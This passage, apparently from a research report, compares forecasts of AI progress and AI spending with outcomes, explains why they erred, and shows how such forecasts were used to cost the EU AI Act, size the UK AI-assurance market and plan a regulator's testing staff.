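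The institute also found that the more and less accurate participants did not differ in their views about long-term risks, including risks from AI. A good record on forecasts two or three years ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year effort to collect probabilistic forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared some of its forecasts with outcomes in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Todd found that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

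The table gives forecasts from the article and error ratios calculated from them (outcome divided by forecast). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The research group METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

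| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | at least 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | at least 2.3 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | 3 hours by April 2026 | at least 1.0 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% | 1.4 |
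| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least 1.1 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most panellists', so the panel's ratios would be worse. The revenue forecast is the closest to a market forecast, and it was the least wrong of the forecasts that outcomes have clearly exceeded. Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed that by July. The final ratio will depend on growth in the second half of the year.

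Todd took part in the contest he was scoring and had argued publicly in 2025 that AI might reach human-level generality by 2030, so he has an interest in concluding that sceptics were wrong. But he reports his own errors in both directions. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 now looks too high, and two of his forecasts were much too low.

Respondents to a survey by the non-profit AI Digest on what would happen in 2025 did better. Their median forecast was about right on most benchmarks, though about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. The respondents were mostly junior and tended to think a catastrophe likely. They also tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon,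 which put them in a good position to forecast a year of fast progress. They still underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The AI Futures Project also published a forecast that was too fast, the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI advances from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers scored its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. At that pace, events take a third longer than predicted, which would narrowly fail Fye's 30% rule. However, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic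 was earning around $65 billion.

In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. A one-year delay is small compared with the decades by which others were wrong, but it means the event took up to three times as long as the leaders had forecast.

The largest errors concerned mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a prize of $1 million. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation of the result could take several years. Binder (2026) records in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that an Anthropic employee, working with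 the company's internal models, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later.

Experts on the institute's panel were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. They were right that it would probably happen, but their answer did not suggest that it would happen within about a year, since a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

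Scores for well-known individuals are less useful than scores for panels, because somebody has to choose whom to score. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of prominent futurists, many of them technology enthusiasts, and found those generally wrong too.

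### Why AI forecasters were too low when others were not

Fye and colleagues found no overall tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late, while nearly every recent count of AI forecasts shows one. Part of the difference comes from when people score the forecasts. If a panel expects an event in 2040 and it happens in 2026, the error is clear in 2026. If the event doesn't happen until 2055, nobody can be sure before 2040 that the panel was too optimistic. An article written in 2026 about forecasts for 2030 or 2054 will therefore show mostly underestimates. The same applies to revenue, where the superforecasters' $90 billion has already proved too low, but Todd's $225 billion could still be reached by the end of December.

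This exaggerates the tendency to forecast too low but did not cause it. The benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament and the question on the share of work tasks done with AI all had fixed dates that have passed, and forecasters guessed too low on all of them.

The older studies have the opposite problem. Any innovation Kahn and Wiener forecast could count as a success if it arrived by 2000, however early, so the clear failures were those that came late or never. Kott and Perconti's rule works the same way, except for a few forecasts that a technology would not arrive. Neither study could have shown that forecasters were too cautious. Only Fye and colleagues measured errors in both directions. They found an even split, but this may understate optimism because comparing dates leaves out predicted events that have never happened, which were the most over-optimistic predictions.

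The mix of subjects explains more. In the 2022 tournament, the people who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, so the error ratios were about 0.03 and 0.02. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A study that pooled the AI and climate questions could have found an even split between overestimates and underestimates, although neither subject had one.

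The tournament's participants were therefore not cautious about technology in general. Forecasting crowds also do not seem to lean consistently in one direction. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

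The effect of question type is less clear. Forecasters underestimated test scores and revenue, and Wall Street underestimated capital expenditure, while technology officers overestimated how quickly their companies would adopt AI. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. This suggests that forecasts tend to be too low for what AI can do and what companies spend, but accurate or too high for how the rest of the economy responds. The share of work tasks done with AI is an exception, as it was higher than most panellists expected.

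A precise question does not by itself lead forecasters to underestimate progress. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judged most earlier AI forecasts not very effective, and suggested that their targets, such as human-level machine intelligence, were too vague to measure. The main exception they cited was a chart in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. Extending the trend correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997. Forecasters of FrontierMath results also had a precise measure, but their forecasts were far too low.

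Chess ratings, however, had followed a steady trend for thirty years, while progress in AI sped up after 2024. The period in which the forecasts were made therefore looks like the most important part of the explanation. Every recent count covers some of the years from 2021 to 2026, and a single acceleration would make many forecasts too low at once, whoever made them. Dozens of missed benchmarks would then be closer to one surprise than to dozens of independent ones. In the 1980s, when expert systems disappointed, INPUT's forecast of AI spending was about three times too high.

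If this is right, the lean could reverse. The panel has already made forecasts that will test it. According to Wladawsky-Berger, its median forecast for worldwide private investment in AI in 2030 is $260 billion, up from $130 billion in 2024. That growth of about 12% a year is less than the 20% that IDC forecast for AI spending in 2020, shortly before its worst errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute began repeating its earliest questions in 2026, so it can track how far panellists change their minds before the answers are known. Another group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030, including several on AI and climate technology.

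## What explains the errors

Forecasters have underestimated spending on AI and overestimated how soon it would change the economy, so neither hype nor caution alone explains their errors. Most of the errors in spending forecasts came from expecting growth to slow and from counting more products as AI. Claims about GDP look too high largely because firms and officials repeated estimates of what AI could add as predictions of what it would add. Commercial interest and official optimism probably contributed, but the evidence for them is weaker.

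### Expecting growth to slow

Growth in a new market usually slows as the market gets larger, so forecasters build a slowdown into their models. If the slowdown comes later than they assumed, the forecast is too low, and each extra year of fast growth adds to the error.

The clearest case is IDC's October 2025 forecast for AI infrastructure, in which IDC attributed most of the larger changes in its server forecast to no longer expecting US demand to slow.

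Gartner has repeatedly predicted that growth in AI spending would slow the following year. In September 2025 it expected growth to fall from 50% that year to 37% in 2026. A year later that slowdown had disappeared from its forecast, but in its January and May editions it had already predicted another for 2027, with growth of 32% and 35% respectively. Its forecast for AI servers changed faster. In September 2025 it expected growth to fall from 91% that year to 23% in 2026, but by January it expected 49% for 2026.

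Even forecasters who thought others too cautious expected growth to slow. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Goldman Sachs analyst Ben Snider and his colleagues told clients that AI spending would exceed the consensus that year but that its growth would begin to slow. Vanguard's figures for the largest cloud companies imply that growth instead rose from 73% in 2025 to about 87% in 2026. Later that year Goldman Sachs again said the consensus, this time for 2027, was probably too conservative, but it projected that AI investment would rise only from 2.5% of US GDP in 2027 to 2.8% in 2028.

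Todd's account of his own errors is similar. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. He reports that his forecasts improved once he corrected this, which suggests that it caused at least some of the error, though he is judging his own work.

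An assumed slowdown explains the error in IDC's August 2020 forecast less well, because IDC expected spending to accelerate. Its figures imply growth of 14% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and 22% a year after that, but the recovery was stronger than it expected. An assumed slowdown also can't explain the errors in IDC's starting figures, such as the accelerated servers it missed in early 2024.

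Assuming that growth will slow does not always make a forecast too low. In 1985 INPUT expected growth in AI sales to halve after 1987, but its forecast for 1990 was still about three times too high.

Forecasters can at least state their assumptions so that readers can change them. Goldman Sachs did this in a 2026 estimate that companies would invest about $7.6 trillion in AI computing, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031. Its notes list the assumptions about the price of a chip, Nvidia's share of computing spending (75%) and growth in computing after 2031 (5% a year).

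### Counting more products as AI

When a firm widens its definition of AI, its later figures rise and its old forecasts look too low. The gap between IDC's narrow and broad definitions of an AI application suggests how large this effect could be. IDC's spending guide forecast $110 billion for 2024 on the narrow definition, and a few months later its tracker forecast $554.3 billion on the broad one, IT-Online reported. IDC still used both definitions in April 2026, according to *Asia/Pacific AI and GenAI Spending to Reach $370 Billion by 2029* (Venkatesh, 2026).

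The stable wording is evidence against this explanation, but the count can grow even when the definition stays the same. IDC's infrastructure tracker includes servers that run traditional applications "with some AI functionality". When a software company adds an assistant to an existing product, the servers that run the product may start to count.

Even IDC, which counts the market broadly, raised its estimate for 2020 after the year had ended. The growth rates in its releases imply a 2020 market of $281 billion in the early 2021 edition, $297 billion in the August 2021 edition, and $318 billion in the September 2022 edition. In early 2021 IDC forecast $327.5 billion for 2021, and it later reported $383.3 billion, an error ratio of 1.17. The higher 2020 figure accounts for about three-quarters of that miss, measured in logarithms. IDC may have found sales it had overlooked or added products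 to its count, but IDC did not give the reason in its releases.

A forecast can also appear wrong because it excludes a newer technology. In December 2023, IDC (2023) forecast an AI software market of nearly $251 billion in 2027, excluding generative AI platforms and applications, which it forecast separately at $55.7 billion. Even if both forecasts came true exactly, comparing the $251 billion with a later total for all AI software would give an error ratio of 1.22.

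Company accounts are the best evidence that wider definitions explain only part of the errors. Goldman Sachs found that analysts also underestimated companies' capital expenditure in 2024 and 2025, and that figure does not depend on what a research firm calls AI.

The effect reversed after the expert systems boom. Vendors stopped calling their products AI, which made the forecasts of the 1980s look less accurate than they were.

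### Repeating potential estimates as predictions

An estimate of potential assumes wide adoption, so the actual gain will usually be smaller. McKinsey's $13 trillion depended on about 70% of companies using some type of AI by 2030. If the gain is proportional to adoption and only 35% of companies use AI by then, the gain would be $6.5 trillion. McKinsey would not have been wrong, because it stated the condition, but anyone who had repeated the $13 trillion as a prediction would have been wrong by a factor of two.

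British and Indian officials dropped such conditions when they quoted Accenture and PwC, and the firms had sometimes dropped them too. Companies have also been slow to meet the conditions. In May 2026 Gartner's John-David Lovelock said that organisations had limited appetite for disruptive change through AI and preferred small improvements in efficiency.

People who had to make an actual prediction did better than the consultancies. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP so far. This suggests the consultancies' figures looked too high partly because the consultancies were answering a different question.

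Some inputs to the estimates are also doubtful. Even with universal adoption, Accenture's estimate would be too high if the firm was wrong to treat AI as a new factor of production, and PwC's would be too high if its survey overstated what consumers would pay for personalised products.

### Commercial interest

Research firms and consultancies earn money from clients who are interested in AI, which gives them a reason to make its future look large. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied how Gartner produces and sells expectations about technology. They spent almost a year with an English local council that was buying a customer-records system, and later observed Gartner's analysts at work and at industry conferences.

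The council's experience shows how much influence an analyst firm gains by defining a market. Gartner's analysts did not know the council's preferred supplier and advised against it. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for its product. Another analyst later met the supplier and was impressed, but some of the council's staff had already turned against it, and the council dropped it.

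Pollock and Williams also found that some mistaken predictions did Gartner little harm. One of its analysts read out old predictions to more than 200 people at a conference and asked whether they had come true. One prediction, from 1996, was that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people raised their hands. The analyst then asked how many campuses had partly online courses, got a somewhat better response and moved on. The audience laughed at some of the failures, and nobody strongly challenged him.

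Gartner was more careful with research that affected sales. One analyst said up to 17 colleagues might review a large or controversial document. Pollock and Williams concluded that loose predictions about an industry's future faced much less scrutiny than rankings of suppliers. They also cited earlier researchers who argued that promoters made big promises to attract sponsors.

If this is right, commercial interest should produce the largest overestimates where nobody can check the result. The GDP estimates from consultancies that sell advice on using AI fit this pattern, as does INPUT's forecast in the 1980s, which was based partly on vendors' hopes. But Pollock and Williams did not study market sizes or AI, or measure whether Gartner's forecasts were too high or too low.

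One likely reason the same interest did not push spending forecasts above the outcome is that a forecast only has to look large when the firm publishes it. In 2020 IDC forecast that AI spending would double in four years, which was large enough for a press release, but by IDC's own later count it more than quadrupled. Clients who set budgets also need a believable figure for the next year or two, and they can compare it with their own sales.

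A research firm loses little by publishing a low first forecast, because it can sell a new report when it raises the forecast. This explanation is plausible, but no firm has confirmed it.

Todd's comparison is further evidence that forecasters' incentives do not determine their errors. The leaders of AI companies had the most to gain from high expectations, but their forecasts were among the most accurate. They also knew their own companies' plans and unreleased systems, and that knowledge seems to have mattered more than their incentive to exaggerate.

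A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Pollock and Williams discuss Moore's law, the prediction that chips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. It came true partly because chip makers believed it and invested accordingly, but they warn that belief alone is not enough. There is little sign of this effect in AI spending, where IDC's forecasts became less accurate as the market drew more attention.

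### Official optimism

Governments have reasons of their own to be optimistic. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments expected faster growth and healthier budgets than they got:

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too high by |
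|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| 2 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| 3 | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

The bias was worse during booms. For each 1% that output was above trend, the three-year growth forecast overshot by about another 0.7 percentage points. Officials apparently treated good years as permanent, the opposite of what IDC and Gartner did with AI spending.

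The euro area's budget rules made official forecasts more optimistic. Member states are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later paper, most of those that broke the limit kept forecasting that they would soon return below it. An optimistic forecast let a government appear to comply without raising taxes or cutting spending. Chile, which insulated its official forecasts from politicians, had no such bias, and its growth forecasts were on average slightly too low.

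Many of the European series run only from 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis must explain part of the error in the longer forecasts. But Frankel cites studies that found the same optimism in France, Italy and Portugal between 1991 and 2002.

The finding carries over poorly to AI targets. Frankel studied forecasts up to three years ahead, and the sample did not include China or India. The incentives are also different, because an optimistic budget forecast helps a government immediately, while an ambitious industry target risks public failure. Officials who expect to be judged on a target have a reason to set it low, as Shanghai did. The European Commission had no obvious reason to underestimate AI adoption, but its projection was also too low.

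A closer parallel is how governments respond to targets. Frankel concluded that political leaders met budget targets by changing their forecasts instead of their policies. Chinese officials exceeded their AI target largely because they changed what they counted, although there is no evidence that they made the change for that purpose.

Official optimism may also explain which GDP estimates governments chose to quote. For example, a large estimate of AI's contribution makes India's growth goal look easier to reach.

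### The forecasts people remember

People usually quote the largest forecast, so well-known forecasts can be too high even if forecasters as a group are not. Suppose ten firms forecast the same market and their log errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The highest forecast will then be, on average, 1.54 doublings above the outcome, or about 2.9 times the actual figure.

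The evidence that this happens with AI comes from individual cases. Governments quoted Accenture and PwC far more often than Analysis Group's much lower estimate. When The Next Platform looked for research to support Jensen Huang's claim about AI spending, it found IDC's forecast. Someone who starts a search with a large number in mind is more likely to find other large numbers.

People can also select forecasts in the opposite direction. Bajarin set out to show in a retrospective that forecasters had not been bullish enough, and most of the examples were forecasts that were too low.

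IDC's two forecasts for 2024 could be used to argue that it underestimated the market or that it overestimated it. The narrow forecast was less than half the spending guide's later figure for that year, and the broad one was more than twice that figure. The second comparison is meaningless because the broad forecast covered a much larger set of products, but a critic who took the forecast from a headline might not notice.

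### Matching explanations to forecasts

| Explanation | Expected direction of error | Forecasts it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting growth to slow | Too low while a boom lasts | IDC on AI infrastructure, Gartner on 2026, Wall Street on capital expenditure |
| Counting more products as AI | Too low in a boom, too high after it | IDC's and Gartner's totals, China's core industry target; in reverse, the 1980s forecasts |
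| Repeating potential as prediction | Too high | GDP gains quoted by the British and Indian governments |
| Commercial interest | Too high, mainly where nobody can check | Accenture and PwC on GDP, INPUT on 1990 |
| Official optimism | Too high | Budget and growth forecasts; for AI, perhaps India's choice of GDP estimates |
| Selective quotation | Usually too high | The best-known GDP estimates |

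We cannot fully separate the effects of unexpected growth and newly counted products on IDC's totals from the public record, because both raise the later figure. The consultancies' GDP estimates would be much the same whether they came from a commercial motive or an honest attempt to describe AI's potential. When a government quotes the largest of those estimates, we cannot tell from the quotation whether officials believed the figure, wanted it to be true or had not heard of a smaller one.

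## Using the forecasts in AI safety policy

Officials and consultants have used market forecasts in AI safety policy mainly to estimate costs and plan staffing. In the cases below, the forecast usually mattered less than the assumptions they combined with it, such as how many AI systems a law would cover or how much checking each one would cost. A spending forecast can still help a regulator plan if the plan allows for errors as large as past ones.

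### The cost of the EU's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and access to loans. To estimate what the law would cost, it commissioned a study from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, started from a market forecast and worked down:

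1. They took two forecasts of the world AI market in 2025, €301 billion from Grand View Research and €144 billion from Allied Market Research.
2. They assumed that the EU would account for 22% of it, or €66 billion and €32 billion.
3. They divided these amounts by €170,000, their assumed cost of an average AI system, which implies about 390,000 or 186,000 systems.
4. They multiplied the number of systems by €29,277, the cost of meeting every requirement for one system. This gave €11.4 billion or €5.5 billion.
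5. They deducted about 36% for work that companies would do anyway and assumed that only 10% of systems were high-risk. The result was €726 million or €347 million in 2025.

The two forecasting firms already disagreed by a factor of three about the size of the market in 2020. Renda and colleagues thought the higher forecast more likely because it was newer, and kept the lower one in case the pandemic had caused a "digital bubble".

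Nobody has published an outcome for the EU on the same definition. IDC's figures imply worldwide AI spending of about €365 billion in 2025 at the study's exchange rate, which is 1.2 times the higher forecast and 2.5 times the lower one. But the EU's share may well have been below 22%, because so much of the growth came from American data centres.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) used the same market range, rounded to €30 billion to €65 billion, but a much lower cost per system. It left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, which it expected competent companies to ensure anyway, and €7,764 for human oversight, which users would pay. That left about €10,000, or €6,000 to €7,000 after deducting the cost of normal business practice. The Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk and estimated a maximum cost of €100 million to €500 million in 2025,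 plus around €100 million for checking compliance.

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal. According to a summary of the same title from the Center's parent organisation (ITIF, 2021), the estimate left out costs that Mueller could not quantify, such as founders moving abroad.

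CEPS's follow-up to the study, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), called Mueller's figure grossly exaggerated. It suggested that he had multiplied all AI investment from 2021 to 2025 by 17%, which is €29,277 as a share of €170,000. The arithmetic supports this, since the higher forecast for the EU adds up to €182 billion over those years, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

With the study's own allowances for normal business practice and for the share of high-risk systems, the five-year total is €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth of Mueller's figure. Adding the cost of certification brings it to €4.4 billion. Both estimates used the same market forecast, and the 13-fold difference came from their assumptions about the law. Almost all of it arose because Mueller applied the full cost to every AI system, although the Act's main requirements cover only high-risk ones.

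Mueller had a better case on small companies. He wrote in a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a smaller company with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS objected that its study put the cost of a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. But the study also adds these together, for a first-year total of up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. CEPS was right, though, that this total applies only to companies without such a system.

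The Commission called the €31 billion estimate "flawed", Tech Monitor reported, but the Center stood by it. The number still appears in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article arguing that the Act is backfiring. However, the article gives a compliance cost of €3.3 billion a year, which it attributes to the trade association DIGITALEUROPE.

The market forecast had little influence on the Commission's choice between policy options. Regulating every AI system would have cost about €3 billion in 2025, compared with at most €500 million for regulating only high-risk systems. Doubling the forecast would have doubled both costs and left their ratio unchanged.

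The Commission did not use the forecast to plan enforcement, where it could have been more useful. It estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on its existing authorities, plus 10 at EU level, for a total of 37 to 685 people. Renda and colleagues' higher forecast implies about 39,000 new high-risk systems in 2025, or between 57 and about 1,050 for each official. Companies would check most of these systems themselves, but a calculation like this would at least have shown that the lower staffing figure was implausible.

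### Britain's action plan and the market for AI assurance

In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aims to spread the use of AI across the economy. When announcing it, the government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. The government valued this at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. Like the PwC and Accenture figures, this is an estimate of potential.

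The government also used growth figures to justify work on safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has treated AI assurance (testing, auditing and certifying AI systems) as an industry to develop. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms in the British market, with gross value added (their contribution to GDP) of £1.01 billion, and forecast that this would reach £6.53 billion by 2035.

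The same document attaches different conditions to that forecast. In the foreword, the minister wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken". In the main text, the department said the market would reach this size if it kept growing as it had for five years, "even if many current market barriers continue to exist". A reader of the foreword would credit the government's programme with growth that the department expected anyway. A UK government press release that day presented the market as set to grow sixfold.

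Ten months later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecast £18.8 billion for the same year from the same starting point, provided that barriers to AI adoption were removed. The department did not explain why the figure had nearly tripled. The £6.53 billion may be a continuation of the trend and the £18.8 billion a more optimistic scenario, so both could come from the same analysis.

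The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year for the UK* presents almost the same amount for 2030, five years earlier. The think tank's figure comes from analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The growth rates implied by the three forecasts are far apart:

| Forecast | Size | Year | Yearly growth from £1.01 billion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
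| DSIT, November 2024 | £6.53 billion | 2035 | 18% |
| DSIT, September 2025 | £18.8 billion | 2035 | 30% |
| Social Market Foundation | £18 billion | 2030 | 62% |

The higher figure is now widely used. A minister cited it to the UK Parliament, along with its condition, and in 2026 the industry body techUK was still repeating it in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

The number of firms is also uncertain. The roadmap gives 524 in its foreword and 161 in its introduction. The 524 include 225 AI developers, 182 firms whose main business is in another area, and only 84 companies that specialise in assurance. An earlier government study found 17 specialists, and some of the increase to 84 may come from a more thorough search.

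DSIT supported its forecast by citing an American trade agency, which had made an even larger forecast that the UK's whole AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. British AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. That revenue would have to grow by 37% a year for 11 years to reach $1 trillion (about £780 billion).

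None of these forecasts measures safety, because sales of poor audits would raise the market's value as much as sales of good ones. DSIT acknowledged in its roadmap that the quality of the services on sale was unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT's £11 million fund for new assurance methods, including ways to address risks from highly capable systems, is better evidence of the government's commitment to testing than either forecast.

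### What a spending forecast can tell a regulator

Market forecasts are most useful for estimating quantities. Dividing forecast spending on AI software by a typical price gives a rough number of systems. Dividing spending on AI chips by their price gives a rough amount of new computing power, which matters for rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Spending by ordinary businesses gives an idea of how fast deployment is spreading.

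Each conversion must use the relevant part of the spending forecast. Renda and colleagues' method, which assumes €170,000 per AI system, was reasonable while most AI spending went on individual applications. Applied to IDC's total for 2026, which includes data centres, it would greatly overcount systems, because a single €10 billion data centre would count as about 59,000 of them. Estimates of computing power must also allow for changes in chip prices.

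Officials cannot tell from spending how much harm a failure would cause or what future models will be able to do. They have to judge both from tests, incidents and expert assessment. The Commission pointed out that small companies' software can affect millions of people, so a product with little revenue can still be dangerous. More computing power usually helps developers build more capable models, but forecasters who knew about the spending still badly underestimated what AI would achieve in mathematics.

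### Sizing a testing team

Consultants have used a market forecast to estimate how many staff regulators would need. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the British government commissioned, considered adding AI duties to 61 existing regulators. It assumed that they had 500 employees each on average and would increase their staff by 1.5%, or 458 people in all. It also assumed that the number of added staff would grow as fast as AI revenue after the first year.

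The underlying government forecast was that AI spending would grow from £16.7 billion in 2020 to £30 billion in 2025, or about 12% a year. At that rate, 458 staff in 2023 would become about 515 in 2024. British AI companies' revenue rose by 68% that year, and at that rate the 458 staff would have become about 770. The forecast covers businesses' spending on AI, while the revenue figure covers AI companies' sales. The government's list of AI companies also grew by 58% that year, perhaps partly because researchers found more of them. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for recruitment planning.

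This example shows how a regulator could allow for such errors. Suppose it has 20 testers who each examine 10 AI systems a year. If a market-research firm forecasts that AI spending will double in four years, and the regulator assumes that the number of systems to test will double too, it would then need 40 testers.

IDC's seven forecasts with a four-year horizon had error ratios of 1.07, 1.48, 1.52, 1.57, 2.11, 2.14 and 3.13. Multiplying the 40 testers by these ratios gives a planning range. The last row of the table represents a slump, using the ratio of about 0.3 for INPUT's forecast in the 1980s.

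| Case | Error ratio | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest IDC ratio | 1.07 | 43 |
| Middle IDC ratio | 1.57 | 63 |
| Second-highest IDC ratio | 2.14 | 86 |
| Highest IDC ratio | 3.13 | 125 |
| Slump like that of the 1980s | 0.3 | 12 |

The best point in this range to plan for depends on the cost of hiring too many testers compared with too few. Suppose a tester costs €120,000 a year and can test 10 systems in that time, and that 1 in 100 systems would, if untested, fail and cause €6 million of harm. If testing prevents those failures, each test prevents €60,000 of harm on average, so a fully occupied tester prevents €600,000 a year. Hiring a tester who isn't needed wastes €120,000 a year, while not hiring one who is needed costs society a net €480,000.

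The regulator should keep hiring as long as the next tester's expected benefit exceeds the salary:

probability that the tester will be needed × €600,000 > €120,000

This holds while the probability is above 20%, so the regulator should have enough testers for at least 80% of cases. A team of 86 would have been large enough for six of IDC's seven error ratios, or 86%, while a team of 84 would have been large enough for only five, or 71%. The regulator should therefore have 86 testers, more than twice the number based on the forecast alone. Adding the slump as an eighth case does not change this number.

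In this example, hiring too few testers causes a much larger loss than hiring too many. If the regulator hires 86 people and needs only 43, it wastes about €5 million a year. If it hires 40 and needs 125, it leaves 850 systems untested, with €51 million of expected harm, or €41 million after subtracting the salaries saved. In practice, a regulator could reduce both losses by giving idle testers other work or by testing the most dangerous systems first.

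The assumed harm affects the result as much as the forecasting error does, and the market forecast can't be used to estimate it. If each test prevented only €24,000 of harm, the regulator should hire 63 people, enough for about half the cases. If each test prevented €600,000, it should hire 125, enough for the worst case in the table.

The raw ratios probably also overstate the number of extra testers needed. Part of IDC's error came from counting more products as AI, and much of the unexpected spending went on data centres, neither of which creates a matching number of new systems to test. A regulator might therefore employ about 63 permanent staff and contract with outside laboratories that could raise its capacity to the equivalent of 86 or more.

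Hiring faster would help as much as a better forecast. If the regulator can recruit and train people in two years instead of four, it needs to forecast only two years ahead. Assuming that errors compound at a constant rate, the median ratio falls from 1.57 to 1.25 and the highest from 3.13 to 1.77.

### Reference-class forecasting and its limits

The calculation above is a simple form of reference-class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate according to how similar estimates turned out. The method comes from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg applied it to the cost of railways, roads and other large projects. A forecaster collects past cases, works out how far each outcome was from its forecast, and either adjusts the new forecast by a typical error or plans for the whole range of past errors. The advantage is that the forecaster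 doesn't have to explain why the errors happened.

Transport planners can draw on hundreds of finished projects, but for four-year forecasts of AI spending there are only seven cases, all from IDC. If these were independent and the next forecast came from the same distribution, its error would be equally likely to take any rank among the eight. The chance of it falling outside the range of the previous seven would then be 2 in 8, or 25%. But IDC's forecasts overlap, and if they amount to only three independent cases, the chance is 2 in 4, or 50%.

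The size of the adjustment also depends on which past forecasts count as similar. The seven IDC forecasts have a geometric mean error ratio of 1.8. The mean is 1.6 without the forecast for 2026, whose ratio is probably overstated, and 1.4 with INPUT's forecast included, though that forecast looked five years ahead.

IDC has raised its expected growth rate since 2020, so a regulator who multiplies its newest forecast by 1.8 may be correcting an error that IDC has already corrected. The past ratios are a better reason to plan for a wide range than to adjust a forecast to a single number. Regulators cannot use this method to adjust estimates of AI's effect on GDP, because those estimates have no measured outcomes to compare against.

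### Three views of how forecasts affect safety policy

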